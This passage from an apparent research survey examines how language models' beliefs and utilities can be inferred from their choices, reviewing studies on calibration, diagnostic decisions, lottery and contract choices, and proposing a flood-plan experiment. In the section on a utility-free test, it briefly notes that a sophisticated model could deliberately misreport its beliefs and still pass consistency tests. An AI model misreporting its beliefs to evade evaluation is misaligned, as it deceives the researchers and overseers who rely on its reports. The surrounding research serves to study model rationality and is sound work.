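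Asking the model for its beliefs avoids this conflict, but the researcher has to work with whatever beliefs the cases produce and assume that the model acts on the number it reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that fine-tuning could teach a model to report distorted probabilities. Asking people for a belief can also change what they do next, but with a language model the researcher can avoid this by asking for the belief and the choice in separate conversations.

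### A distorted belief or a different utility?

Suppose a model always acts as if the odds of rain were k times the stated odds, where the odds are the chance of rain divided by the chance of dry weather. If the prompt puts the chance of rain at p, the model acts on

q = kp / (kp + 1 − p).

Let d₁ be the advantage of taking the umbrella in the rain, and d₂ its advantage when it is dry. The model takes the umbrella when qd₁ + (1 − q)d₂ is positive. Multiplying by kp + 1 − p, which is always positive, turns this into

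p(kd₁) + (1 − p)d₂ > 0.

A model that believes the forecast, but has every difference in the rain column multiplied by k, follows the same rule as a model that multiplies the forecast's odds of rain by k. In the umbrella example, d₁ is 8 and d₂ is −4, so a model that believes the forecast takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above one third. A model that doubles the odds of rain takes it above 20 percent, and so does a model that believes the forecast but values the umbrella's protection at 16 instead of 8. Offering more acts doesn't distinguish these two models, because k multiplies the whole column. With more than two states, each state can have its own factor.

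Choice rates distinguish these two models only if the noise is the same at every belief. If it is, the log-odds of taking the umbrella under the logistic rule are (20p − 4)/τ for the model with the higher utility and (20p − 4)/[τ(1 + p)] for the model with the distorted belief. When rain is certain, the first is twice the second. But if the noise can vary with the belief, either model could produce either pattern.

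Many other distortions are just as hard to detect. Suppose there are two states, and the model acts on a continuous, strictly increasing function of the stated probability. The switching points move, but their order stays the same. With two or three acts, any transitive arrangement of switching points fits some table, so no test on the switching points can reveal the distortion.

A fourth act gives the test some power, though perhaps very little. Suppose Ann, whose four acts appeared earlier, acts on p² whenever someone tells her p. Each switching point then moves to its square root:

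| Comparison | Belief she acts on | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.2 | 0.4472 |
| a over c | 0.4 | 0.6325 |
| b over c | 0.5 | 0.7071 |
| b over d | 0.6 | 0.7746 |
| c over d | 0.8 | 0.8944 |
| a over d | 0.5 | 0.7071 |

The first five stated probabilities predict 0.7075 for the sixth, but she switches at 0.7071. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to locate her switching points to within a few hundredths of a percentage point. The gap is small because, over this range, squaring a probability is almost the same as applying a suitable function of the form (αp + β)/(γp + δ). Applying an increasing function of that form, such as multiplying the odds, leaves choices that fit a table perfectly.

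The test also depends on which acts the researcher offers. Ann's switching points are symmetrical around one half, so they can't reveal any distortion that treats both ends of the scale alike, such as one that raises 10 percent to 20 and lowers 90 to 80. Acts with less symmetrical switching points make a better test. If the undistorted switching points are 1, 10.5, 20, 37, 55 and 90 percent, a model that acts on p² switches between a and d at 60.8 percent, but its other five switching points predict 62.3.

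Another approach is to change something that could affect the belief but shouldn't affect the utilities. Suppose the model doubles the odds of whichever state the prompt mentions first. It then switches to the umbrella at a 20 percent chance of rain when the prompt mentions rain first, and at 50 percent when it mentions dry weather first. The order shouldn't change how bad it is to get soaked, so the shift suggests that the model misjudges the odds.

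### State-dependent utility

Philosophers and economists face a similar problem when they infer people's beliefs from their choices. Baccelli (2015) discusses a case that Aumann put to Savage in a letter (*Do bets reveal beliefs?*). Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and an observer offers him bets to find out how likely he thinks it is to succeed. Suppose he gives success a 50 percent chance, but would enjoy money only half as much if she died. As with the taxi vouchers, his bets depend only on the product of probability and utility, so he bets exactly like a man who enjoys money equally in both cases and thinks success twice as likely as failure. His choices satisfy all of Savage's postulates, and Savage's method assigns him a probability of two thirds for success.

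In a more extreme version, nothing would matter to Mr. Smith after his wife's death. He would pay nothing for a bet on failure, so Savage would conclude that he thought failure impossible.

Preferences stay the same if one multiplies the probability of each state by any positive number, divides the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescales the probabilities to add to one. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that, with two states, any belief strictly between 0 and 1 can represent the same preferences if one adjusts the utilities to match.

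According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), choices among acts identify beliefs only if one assumes, as Savage did, that utility doesn't depend on the state. Suppose a researcher offers a model a choice between 10 points if it rains and 10 points if it stays dry. If points are worth the same in either case, a model that switches to the rain bet at a stated chance of rain of one third, instead of one half, is acting on twice the stated odds of rain. The assumption is easier to accept for abstract points than for a taxi voucher, which may be worth more in the rain.

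Baccelli prefers Karni and Schmeidler's method, in which the agent ranks lotteries whose prizes include the state itself, such as "a 50 percent chance that the operation succeeds and you have 100 dollars". The stated probabilities replace the agent's own beliefs, so a researcher can infer the utilities in each state from these rankings, and then infer the beliefs from ordinary bets. Baccelli concedes that some of these rankings don't correspond to any possible choice, because nobody chooses which belief to hold. A researcher can still ask a language model for them, but the answers help only if the model takes the stated probabilities at face value, and whether it does is what the researcher wanted to find out.

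*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) notes that the ambiguity does not affect predictions of choices among acts. That is true as long as the distortion stays the same. A table with 16 in place of 8 predicts the umbrella choices of a model that doubles the odds of rain. But if a clearer prompt removes the doubling, the predictions fail, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model now cares less about getting wet.

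### A test that assumes no particular utility

Yamin and colleagues ask whether any roughly rational agent who really held the reported belief could have made the same choices. Their agent picks a probability q(a) for each action a so as to maximize

Σ q(a) × (expected utility of a) − C(q),

where C is a convex cost attached to the choice probabilities. One such cost gives the logistic rule, and another gives an agent who is reluctant to depart from a default policy. The utilities can be any numbers that depend only on the action and the state, provided that a change of belief can alter how the actions compare. If they could also depend on how the prompt describes the case, they could explain any behavior.

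An agent of this kind must satisfy two conditions. The first is conditional independence, which means that once we know the reported belief, also knowing the action doesn't help us predict the true state. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent chance of heart disease for each of a hundred patients and diagnoses it in forty of them. If 45 percent of those forty have the disease, but only 20 percent of the other sixty do, then the model's diagnoses reflect information that its reports leave out. This can't happen if the report is the agent's belief, because the agent's choice probabilities depend on the patient only through that belief. The condition holds even for agents who weight probabilities nonlinearly, as in the psychological models of risk.

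The second condition, monotonicity, requires actions to follow the reported belief. For two states, let d(a) be the utility of action a if the patient is ill minus its utility if the patient is healthy, and let m be the average of d(a) over the actions, weighted by how often the model chooses each. As the reported probability rises, m must not fall. To see why, take two beliefs p and p′, with averages m and m′. At p, the agent likes the choice probabilities for p at least as much as those for p′, and at p′ the reverse is true. Adding the two comparisons cancels the cost C and leaves

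(p′ − p)(m′ − m) ≥ 0.

The researcher doesn't need to know the values of d(a), because a linear program can search for values that satisfy the condition.

Yamin and colleagues prove that the two conditions are also sufficient. If monotonicity holds, then by a theorem of Rockafellar's, there is a cost that makes the observed choice rates optimal at every reported belief. This cost is convex but may be flat in places, which their original definition excludes. Conditional independence then ensures that the agent's actions relate to the true states in the same way the model's do.

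Passing both tests means only that the data have not refuted the report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass. The tests also cannot detect the distortions described earlier. A model that reports p and acts on p² passes, because p² contains the same information as p and rises with it. The tests can therefore show whether a report contains the right information in the right order, but not whether the model acts on the exact number it reports.

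### Four diagnostic tasks

The experiments cover structural heart disease, diabetes, and fever and colic in children. The first two use real patient data, and the other two use probability models that a pediatric expert built. For each task, Yamin and colleagues drew 200 cases and ran each one five times with GPT-5 (at high and at minimal reasoning effort), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked the model for the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another asked whether it could decide and which diagnosis it would give if it had to. They counted "can't decide" as a third action, deferring.

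Conditional independence failed in all 16 combinations of task and model. Recalibrating the reports did not restore it. To measure the failure, Yamin and colleagues trained one program to predict the patient's true condition from the reported probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the action. It also shows how much reports varied between runs of the same prompt, and how much they changed when the prompt included a statement that squared error would determine the score.

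| Model | Error reduction from adding the action | Variation between runs (percentage points) | Change with announced scoring (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 4.9% | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 6.2% | 11 | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 10 | 22 |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but the results differ greatly between tasks. For heart disease, adding the action reduced the error by 10 percent for GPT-5 at high effort and by 22 percent for DeepSeek R1. For diabetes, it made almost no difference except with Llama, where it reduced the error by about 30 percent.

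Monotonicity held up better. Yamin and colleagues sorted the reports into five groups, from lowest to highest, and looked for values of d(a) that made m rise from each group to the next. In nine of the 16 combinations, m clearly rose at every step where the choice rates changed. In six, the data were consistent with no rise at some step. Only Llama on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity.

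They also checked whether the reports were consistent with each other. A patient's chance of heart disease should equal the average of the chances with an abnormal heart tracing and with a normal one, weighted by how likely each result is. The models departed from this rule considerably more than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities did, and models that did well on the other tests did not necessarily do well on this one. A model can thus act on its reported probabilities even if those probabilities are inconsistent with each other.

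Noise may explain the failures of conditional independence. If a model's report varies by about ten percentage points from run to run, any one report is a noisy measurement of whatever guides its choices. The action is a second noisy measurement of the same thing, so it adds information even if a single belief guides both.

### Bets, penalties and abstentions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, examine how models revise their beliefs when they receive new evidence, and whether they then act on them. Among other things, they test whether a model bets in the direction of its own belief, and they find inconsistency. A bet in the wrong direction is harder to explain than a slightly misplaced switching point. If a model reports a 70 percent chance of an event and bets against it at even odds, either the odds it acts on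 are less than 43 percent of the odds it reported, or winning is worth more than 2.3 times as much to it when the event doesn't happen as when it does. If the direction of its bets is unrelated to its reports, no increasing function from the probabilities it reports to the probabilities it acts on can explain them.

Two studies seem to disagree about whether models use their confidence when they make decisions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) finds that models often describe their uncertainty accurately but fail to use it to reduce their losses. Even when a prompt sets severe penalties for errors, they act as if the penalties were close to zero. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), however, finds that the confidence of Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, predicts when the model declines to answer.

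Both can be right, because they test different things. Gemma declined more often when its confidence was lower and when the prompt set a higher threshold for answering, which is the monotonic pattern. To act correctly under a penalty, a model must also adopt the penalty in the prompt as its own utility. A model that answers despite a severe penalty may be acting on the belief it reports but giving the penalty little weight.

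With no confidence threshold in its instructions, Gemma tended to decline when its measured confidence was below 38.6 percent. If it acts on that measured confidence, it behaves as if a correct answer gained about 1.6 times as much utility as a wrong answer lost, compared with not answering. If it is more confident than measured, the ratio is lower. The same ambiguity affects *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), which fits a utility function to each model's decisions using the chances of success that the model reports.

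### One hidden belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) treat each answer a model gives as a noisy sign of a hidden belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average. For each case, they asked for 16 answers in separate prompts. Three were judgments of how likely the event was, and 13 were decisions that depended on it.

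They then assigned each case a single number z between 0 and 1. The reported probability varies around z, and the log-odds of a yes in decision j are

αⱼ + βⱼ × log-odds(z),

where βⱼ is positive. A higher z thus always makes yes more likely, and the model says yes half the time when the log-odds of z are −αⱼ/βⱼ. The values of α and β are the same for all cases. Only z differs from case to case, so if the answers to a case have little to do with each other, no choice of z can predict them.

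To test this, Smolin and Wilder estimated z for new cases from the three judgments and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95 percent of pairs of cases in the right order, where guessing would get half right, and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, or allowing more flexible curves, didn't improve the predictions.

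The estimated beliefs also nearly satisfied conditional independence. For capable models, the remaining dependence between a decision and the true state averaged less than 5 percent of the rate at which the event occurred. This supports the idea that noise in single reports explains some of the earlier failures, although the two studies used different tasks and models. A single reported probability was still a good measurement. In the best models, its predictive performance above chance was over 90 percent of that of all the other answers combined.

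Twelve of the decisions came in three equivalent forms. A prompt might tell the model to say yes if the probability is at least 20 percent, state that missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1. All three imply the same threshold for an agent that maximizes expected points. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, followed the instructions most closely. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than they did in the other two forms.

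A misplaced threshold raises the identification problem again. Suppose a model with an instructed threshold of 20 percent says yes only when the probability it reports is above 30 percent. It may act on odds about 1.7 times lower than it reports, or it may give false alarms about 1.7 times the weight the prompt specifies. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the reluctance to bet. But if the threshold differs between equivalent forms, a distortion common to all of them can't be the whole explanation.

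Their results are better evidence for a single belief than for a single utility table. Each decision has only two acts and two states, so any rule with one threshold fits some table, and the sum test for three or more acts doesn't apply.

### Does a model have beliefs at all?

Some people object to using the word "belief" for language models. Jessica Hullman satirizes the objection in *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*. Her speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions", then "risk representations" and finally "pseudo-probability vectors", but the audience rejects every term. Several readers defended the audience in the comments. One, Dale Lehman, argued that "belief" implies a kind of consciousness that computers don't have and invites people to treat a machine as a person. Another said that language models only generate text and can't check it against the world.

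On the other side, a commenter cited a classic study by the economist John Rust, who inferred Harold Zurcher's rule for replacing bus engines by looking only at when he replaced them. The analysis would have been the same whether or not Zurcher was human.

Smolin and Wilder take a similar approach, which philosophers call interpretationism. On this view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. A belief is then whatever single quantity predicts the system's answers in the way a belief should. Wilder adds in an essay that the quantity has to play the role that a belief plays in a rational agent, since a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He sees no way to do without a standard like this, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences could explain any behavior.

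Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. This denial has little bearing on whether a single utility function can represent a model's choices, because a utility table only needs numbers that work as probabilities. Lehman's worry about how people will understand the word "belief" is a good reason to explain it, but it doesn't affect whether such numbers exist. A more relevant doubt is whether the hidden quantity is a probability. It could be a rough score for how ill a patient looks, which the model turns into a percentage in one prompt and a decision in another. Smolin and Wilder suggest something like this for the weaker models, whose thresholds vary with the wording.

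It is also unclear whether a belief would belong to the model as a whole, to a single conversation, or to a persona. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about each case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually not as well as answers that shared the same reasoning did. Two conversations with the same model can therefore involve somewhat different beliefs, which complicates any experiment that elicits the belief in one conversation and the choice in another. Wilder raises the same question about personas. If a model acts very differently in two roles, it may be one agent with incoherent beliefs, or a platform that simulates two agents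 with separate beliefs.

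## Language-model choices under uncertainty within one task

No published experiment seems to apply Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions, or Perea's, to a language model, though one may exist because studies of model preferences appear so often. Such an experiment would keep the acts the same, change only the stated belief, and check whether one utility table fits all the rankings. Some studies do part of this by testing whether a model's rankings are transitive, but they state no probabilities. Others vary a probability but offer only two options.

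A theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) uses closely related mathematics to study a judge's ranking of language models, rather than a model's own ranking. It treats prompts as states and a model's replies as outcomes, and shows when the judge's ranking can be represented by assigning each reply a value for each prompt.

It helps to test the assumptions of expected utility one at a time. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which includes an illustrative application to language models, points out that pairwise choices can conflict with expected utility without showing which assumption failed. Most readers take the choices in the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about lotteries, to violate the independence axiom. Isaac Levi instead kept independence and gave up the assumption that people can compare any two options. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026)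 puts paired questions of this kind to language models, so a violation there doesn't show which assumption failed either.

### Rankings without stated probabilities

The order condition has the most evidence behind it. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot". Each prompt asked which of two states of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, sampled repeatedly, and fitted a mean utility μ and a variance σ² to each outcome, so that the chance of choosing x over y is

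Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This works much like the logistic rule, except that every outcome has its own noise level.

For the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 percent, compared with 25 percent if the choices were made by coin toss. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome (religions, animals, countries and policies). The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 percent for each of the 28 combinations of model and kind of outcome.

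These results support a stable ranking only at the beliefs the model already holds, because the prompts don't change those beliefs. Some outcomes also suggest what else has happened in the world. "AIs gain the legal right to own property", another item on the list, is one of these, so its fitted utility includes the model's guesses about those other events, as with the large flat in the first section.

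*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tests six properties, using the scores that models give to each possible answer. The models largely satisfied them, and most came close to perfect completeness. They did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a third option leave the odds between the first two unchanged. This property is different from the independence axiom for lotteries. When a model violates it, utilities estimated from choices between two options may not predict what the model picks from a list of four, so a test of a utility table should offer two acts at a time.

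Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, study a kind of choice that resembles expected utility mathematically but involves no probabilities. A model chooses between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. For drugs, these are efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option is better on everything. If d(f) is option A's advantage on attribute f, counted in levels, the fitted log-odds of choosing A are

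β₀ + Σ β(f) d(f).

The attributes replace states, and their weights replace probabilities. Freedman and Toni fix the value of each level and estimate the weights, whereas in a test of a utility table, the prompt supplies the weights and the researcher estimates the values.

They fitted this rule to 400 problems and tested it on another 100, separately for each subject and for four families of models, with and without extended reasoning. Each problem had four versions, each run three times. The rule matched 80.4 percent of the held-out choices. The attribute that the models named as most important had the largest fitted contribution only 61 percent of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as packaging symmetry, when it replaced durability.

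Part of the gap between 80 and 61 percent could come from the rule, which assumes, for example, that going from low to medium counts as much as going from medium to high. But a poor fit can't explain every case. For GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning, the rule predicted 86.5 percent of the choices between pieces of software but matched only 36.8 percent of the attributes the model named. A researcher who wants a model's utilities should therefore infer them from its choices instead of asking the model for them.

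### One switching point as a probability changes

When there are two states, the combination condition allows the preference between two acts to switch only once as the probability of one state rises. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tests this under the name of continuity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms it examines, along with completeness, transitivity and independence. In a sample question, the model chooses between 20 dollars for certain and a gamble that pays 30 dollars with probability p and 10 dollars otherwise. The probability rises from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, and a model loses marks if its preference switches more than once. A model that answered all 21 questions by coin toss would pass about once in 50,000 attempts.

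The weakness of the continuity and independence tests is that their prompts tell the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model can therefore pass by calculating that the gamble is worth more on average when p is above 50 percent, which shows that it can pursue a goal someone else gave it. The tests of completeness and transitivity do not always include such a goal, and some use moral dilemmas instead.

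Models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned at length before answering. For continuity and independence, this may reflect better arithmetic. But Tak and colleagues found a similar result in an experiment that let the model choose its own goal. They offered a sure sum of 10 to 100 dollars or a gamble whose expected value was 5 to 15 percent higher or lower. With extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply to the gamble when its expected value exceeded the sure sum. It also took stated probabilities almost exactly at face value. Without extended reasoning, models' rates of choosing the gamble often hardly changed as its expected value rose. Flat rates don't rule out a utility table, since very noisy choices also produce them, but the table would predict little about the model's choices.

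Money may be a poor choice of outcome. In one transcript, Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it preferred $20 or $30. The model reasoned that an AI can't receive money, concluded that it should reply "Indifferent", and then chose $30.

The models also chose between two urns, with a prize for drawing a red ball. One urn held equal numbers of red and black balls, and the other held an unknown mix. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. The worst-case rule predicts this choice, but so does an ordinary belief that fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn are red. Offering the same prize for a black ball could distinguish these explanations. If a model has a single belief about the mix and strictly prefers the known urn when red wins, it must prefer the unknown urn when black wins. An Olmo model looked neutral between the urns, but its choices mostly followed the order of the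 options.

### Utilities of lotteries

*Utility Engineering* compares the utility of a lottery with the utilities of its outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues added lotteries such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the list and estimated their utilities from pairwise choices in the same way. If the model maximizes expected utility, a lottery's utility should equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The average gap between the two was smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

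The same trend appeared when the prompt stated no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the party's possible candidates. In this version, the correlation between a model's error and its MMLU score was −0.68. Better models therefore tend to come closer to expected utility, but this doesn't show that any of them satisfies the axioms.

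The test also requires more than the axioms do. Choices between outcomes that are certain determine only how the outcomes rank, so the fitted distances between utilities come from how consistently the model picks one outcome over another. Suppose the fit gives outcomes A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, but the model is indifferent between B and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of A and a 20 percent chance of C. The lottery then has a fitted utility of 0.5, like B, but an expected utility of 0.8, so the test records an error of 0.3. Yet expected utility would account for all these preferences if B had a utility of 0.8. A large error could therefore mean only that consistency is a bad measure of distance. A small error is more informative, because two independent ways of measuring utility then agree.

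Later work has confirmed the rankings more clearly than the lottery result. The seven-model replication covers choices between outcomes, not between gambles on them. Other work infers preferences from decisions with uncertain results within a single task.

### Work contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* infers a utility for money from models' decisions to accept or decline work. The researchers offered each model 512 sequences of nine programming contracts, and selected the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. The model earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. It estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined each contract in a single reply, without extended reasoning.

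They grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far, w, and found the reported chance of success that best separated accepted from declined contracts in each group. At this threshold t, the model should be indifferent, which gives

t u(w + 1) + (1 − t) u(w − 1) = u(w).

If t is 60 percent at every level of profit, each additional dollar is worth two thirds as much as the one before. The models kept close to their thresholds, and all the recovered utility functions increased with profit and showed risk aversion.

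Only the first of these findings tests an aspect of expected utility, which is again the combination condition, for two acts and two states. Its average fit is somewhat too favorable, because the average gives every level of profit equal weight even though at most two of the 512 sequences can reach a profit of 8 dollars before the last contract.

An increasing utility function was guaranteed to fit, whatever the thresholds between 0 and 100 percent. Profit can take 17 values when a contract is offered, so there are 17 thresholds. The utility function assigns a utility to each of 19 amounts, from −9 to 9 dollars. Two of these utilities are arbitrary, which leaves 17 to fit the 17 thresholds, and the equation guarantees that the resulting function increases.

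The risk aversion has other possible explanations. One is that the prompt told the model to maximize profit, but also to decline any contract on which it was not confident of success. Another is that all the models overestimated their chances. A model that partly corrects for this might treat a reported 60 percent as an even chance, and its choices would then look risk averse even if it were only maximizing average profit.

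A new kind of contract would test the recovered utilities. If the threshold is 60 percent at every level of profit, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, then u(2) is 1.67 and u(−1) is −1.5. A model with no profit or loss so far should therefore accept a contract that pays 2 dollars for success and costs 1 dollar for failure whenever its chance of success is above 47 percent. The calculation treats each contract as the last one, so this offer is best made at the end of a sequence.

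### Costs inferred from diagnoses

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use the four diagnostic tasks and the models from the previous section, and again ask for the probability and the decision separately. They assume that a correct diagnosis carries no loss, that a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral each carry a fixed loss, and that the model chooses by the logistic rule. They find the ratios between these losses that best fit the decisions.

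Consistency is measured by how often the model makes the decision with the lowest expected cost. The costs are fitted separately for each kind of prompt. One prompt gives only the patient's details, while others add the model's own earlier estimate of the probability, the true probability or a set of costs to use. The last column uses the costs the model states when asked instead of the fitted ones.

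| Model | Details only | Own estimate added | True probability added | Costs added | Stated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% | 77.4% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% | 73.7% | 41.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 76.7% | 54.8% |

The columns where the prompt gives a probability are probably the best existing evidence that one utility table can fit a model's choices at many beliefs. For GPT-5 at high effort, fixed costs account for almost every decision. But the test is not very demanding, because two cost ratios can reproduce any two thresholds. Any model that diagnoses health below one probability of illness, diagnoses illness above a higher one, and defers in between would score 100 percent.

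The same prompts also elicit the diagnosis the model would give if it had to choose, which allows a stricter test. Suppose the model diagnoses health when the probability of illness is below 5 percent, diagnoses illness when it is above 80 percent, and defers in between. If a false alarm has a penalty of 1, these thresholds imply a penalty of 0.2 for deferring and 4 for missing a case, so the forced diagnosis should switch at 20 percent. A switch at 40 percent would be inconsistent with these penalties, but it would still fit a utility table that makes deferral worse for a sick patient than for a healthy one. If the penalty for deferral can depend on the patient's health, a table can fit any switching point from 5 to 80 percent.

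Models that hardly vary their answers can also score highly. Given only the patient's details, the models almost always deferred in some tasks. A utility function with a very small penalty for deferring fits this behavior whatever the model believes.

When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if deferral had become more costly. Yamin and colleagues tested whether a change in belief alone could explain this. They kept the costs fitted to the original decisions, replaced the model's estimates with the true probabilities, and calculated how much its decisions should improve. The predicted improvements correlated at −0.26 with the actual ones. When they refitted the costs to the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. So the costs inferred from one prompt did not predict what the same model would do in the same task when the prompt included a probability.

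They conclude that stating a probability changes the model's effective preferences, but it might instead change what the model expects to learn. A doctor defers in order to run more tests, so the value of deferring, like that of the option to postpone in an earlier section, depends on what the tests might show. A model given a definite 30 percent may assume that the tests are already done. It would then defer less, even though the utility it assigned to each kind of error had not changed.

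Prescribing costs only partly worked. The fitted ratios usually moved toward the prescribed ones, but some stopped short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. The actual gains correlated at 0.56 with the gains predicted for a model that fully adopted the prescribed costs, and at 0.91 with those predicted from the costs the model appeared to adopt. The main problem was therefore that the models adopted the wrong costs, not that no costs could explain their choices. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

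The models' own statements predicted their decisions worst, and the models usually exaggerated how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. Yamin and colleagues treat this as the models' failure to describe their own goals. But the models were asked what the relative costs should be, not which costs they had used, and a person can sincerely recommend one standard while applying another.

### A direct test

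A direct test needs four acts, a question with no correct answer, and outcomes that a model can care about without owning anything. Suppose a flood will reach a fictional village from the north or from the south, and the council can adopt one of four plans:

| | Flood from the north destroys | Flood from the south destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Plan a | nothing | chapel, playing field, greenhouse |
| Plan b | orchard | chapel, playing field |
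| Plan c | orchard, footbridge | chapel |
| Plan d | orchard, footbridge, bandstand | nothing |

A model that wants to save as much as possible ranks the plans in the order a, b, c, d when it is sure the flood will come from the north, and in the opposite order when it is sure the flood will come from the south. Its preference within each of the six pairs should switch at some level of belief between these two certainties. The switching point for a and b depends on how much the model values the orchard compared with the greenhouse, which cannot be calculated. If the losses add up, and the orchard and chapel are worth 4 each, the footbridge and playing field 5 each, and the bandstand and greenhouse 1 each, the model has the same six switching points as Ann.

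Each prompt would state the chance of a flood from the north, describe two of the plans in words, and ask which one the council should adopt, without specifying what to maximize. Every query would start a new conversation. The researcher would vary the order of the plans and of the two directions, to cancel any bias toward whatever comes first. With 21 probabilities from 0 to 100 percent, six pairs of plans, and 40 runs of each question, this would take 5,040 queries. A control version would assign points to each building and ask the model to save as many points as possible. A model that fails the control may just be bad at averaging.

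The majority choices can then be used to test order and combination. For order, the choices among the four plans should not form a cycle at any probability. For combination, the choice between any two plans should switch at most once as the probability changes. Continuity is harder to test, because no finite set of probabilities can refute it. Adding chances of one in a thousand and one in a million would at least reveal a model that abandons a plan as soon as a disaster becomes possible.

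The most informative test uses five of the switching points to predict the sixth, as for Ann and Beth. Suppose that each pair's log-odds change by at least 1 for every five percentage points near its switching point. Forty runs at each probability then locate each switching point with a standard error of at most about 0.8 points. For switching points like Ann's, the difference between the measured and predicted sixth point has a standard error of at most about 1.7 points. The test would probably detect Beth's discrepancy of 5 points, but not a discrepancy of 1 point. Halving the error takes four times as many runs, so it makes sense to add runs only near the switching points. A pilot study should also look for buildings that give less symmetrical switching points than Ann's, because symmetrical ones can hide a distortion of the probabilities.

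The diversity condition requires at least four states, so in the second stage the flood could also come from the east or the west. The researcher would choose the new losses so that plan b does best in a flood from the east and plan c in a flood from the west. If each direction's chance is a multiple of 20 percent, there are 56 beliefs. Running each of the six pairs of plans 20 times at every belief would take 6,720 queries and give 336 majority choices. A utility table now has 11 free numbers to account for those choices. One could fit the table to the 280 choices that do not compare a with d, then see how many of the other 56 it predicts.

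The researcher can establish that all 24 orderings occur by finding one belief that gives every direction some chance and leaves the model indifferent among all four plans. If a table fits, and the advantages of a over b, b over c and c over d are independent, small changes to this belief produce every ordering. If there is no such belief, Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't apply, but Perea's still can, because no plan dominates another.

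The second stage also detects a shortcut that the first misses. A model might consider only the most likely flood direction and pick the plan that does better for it. With two directions, all six pairs then switch at 50 percent, and a table fits. With four, suppose plan a does better in floods from the north and west, and plan b does better in floods from the south and east. The model picks a when the north has a 40 percent chance and the south and east have 30 percent each, and also when the west has the 40 percent chance instead. At the equal mixture of these two beliefs, the north and west have 20 percent each and the south and east still have 30 percent each, so the model picks b. This violates the combination condition. The 56 beliefs do not include these three, so the researcher should add them.

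## Whether the same utility holds across contexts

Suppose a utility table fits a model's choices among the four flood plans when the model advises the council. A researcher could test whether the table also predicts its choices among the same plans in other contexts, for example when the model is asked to speak as the mayor or to treat the flood as part of a board game.

### One table or several

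To test whether the same utility holds across contexts, the researcher asks the same questions at the same stated probabilities in each context, sets some of the choices aside, and fits the rest twice, once with a single utility table for all contexts and once with a separate table for each. Under the logistic rule, a table for four acts and two states has six unknowns, so separate tables for three contexts have 18. The shared fit has eight, because the noise may differ between contexts, which adds two noise levels estimated relative to the third.

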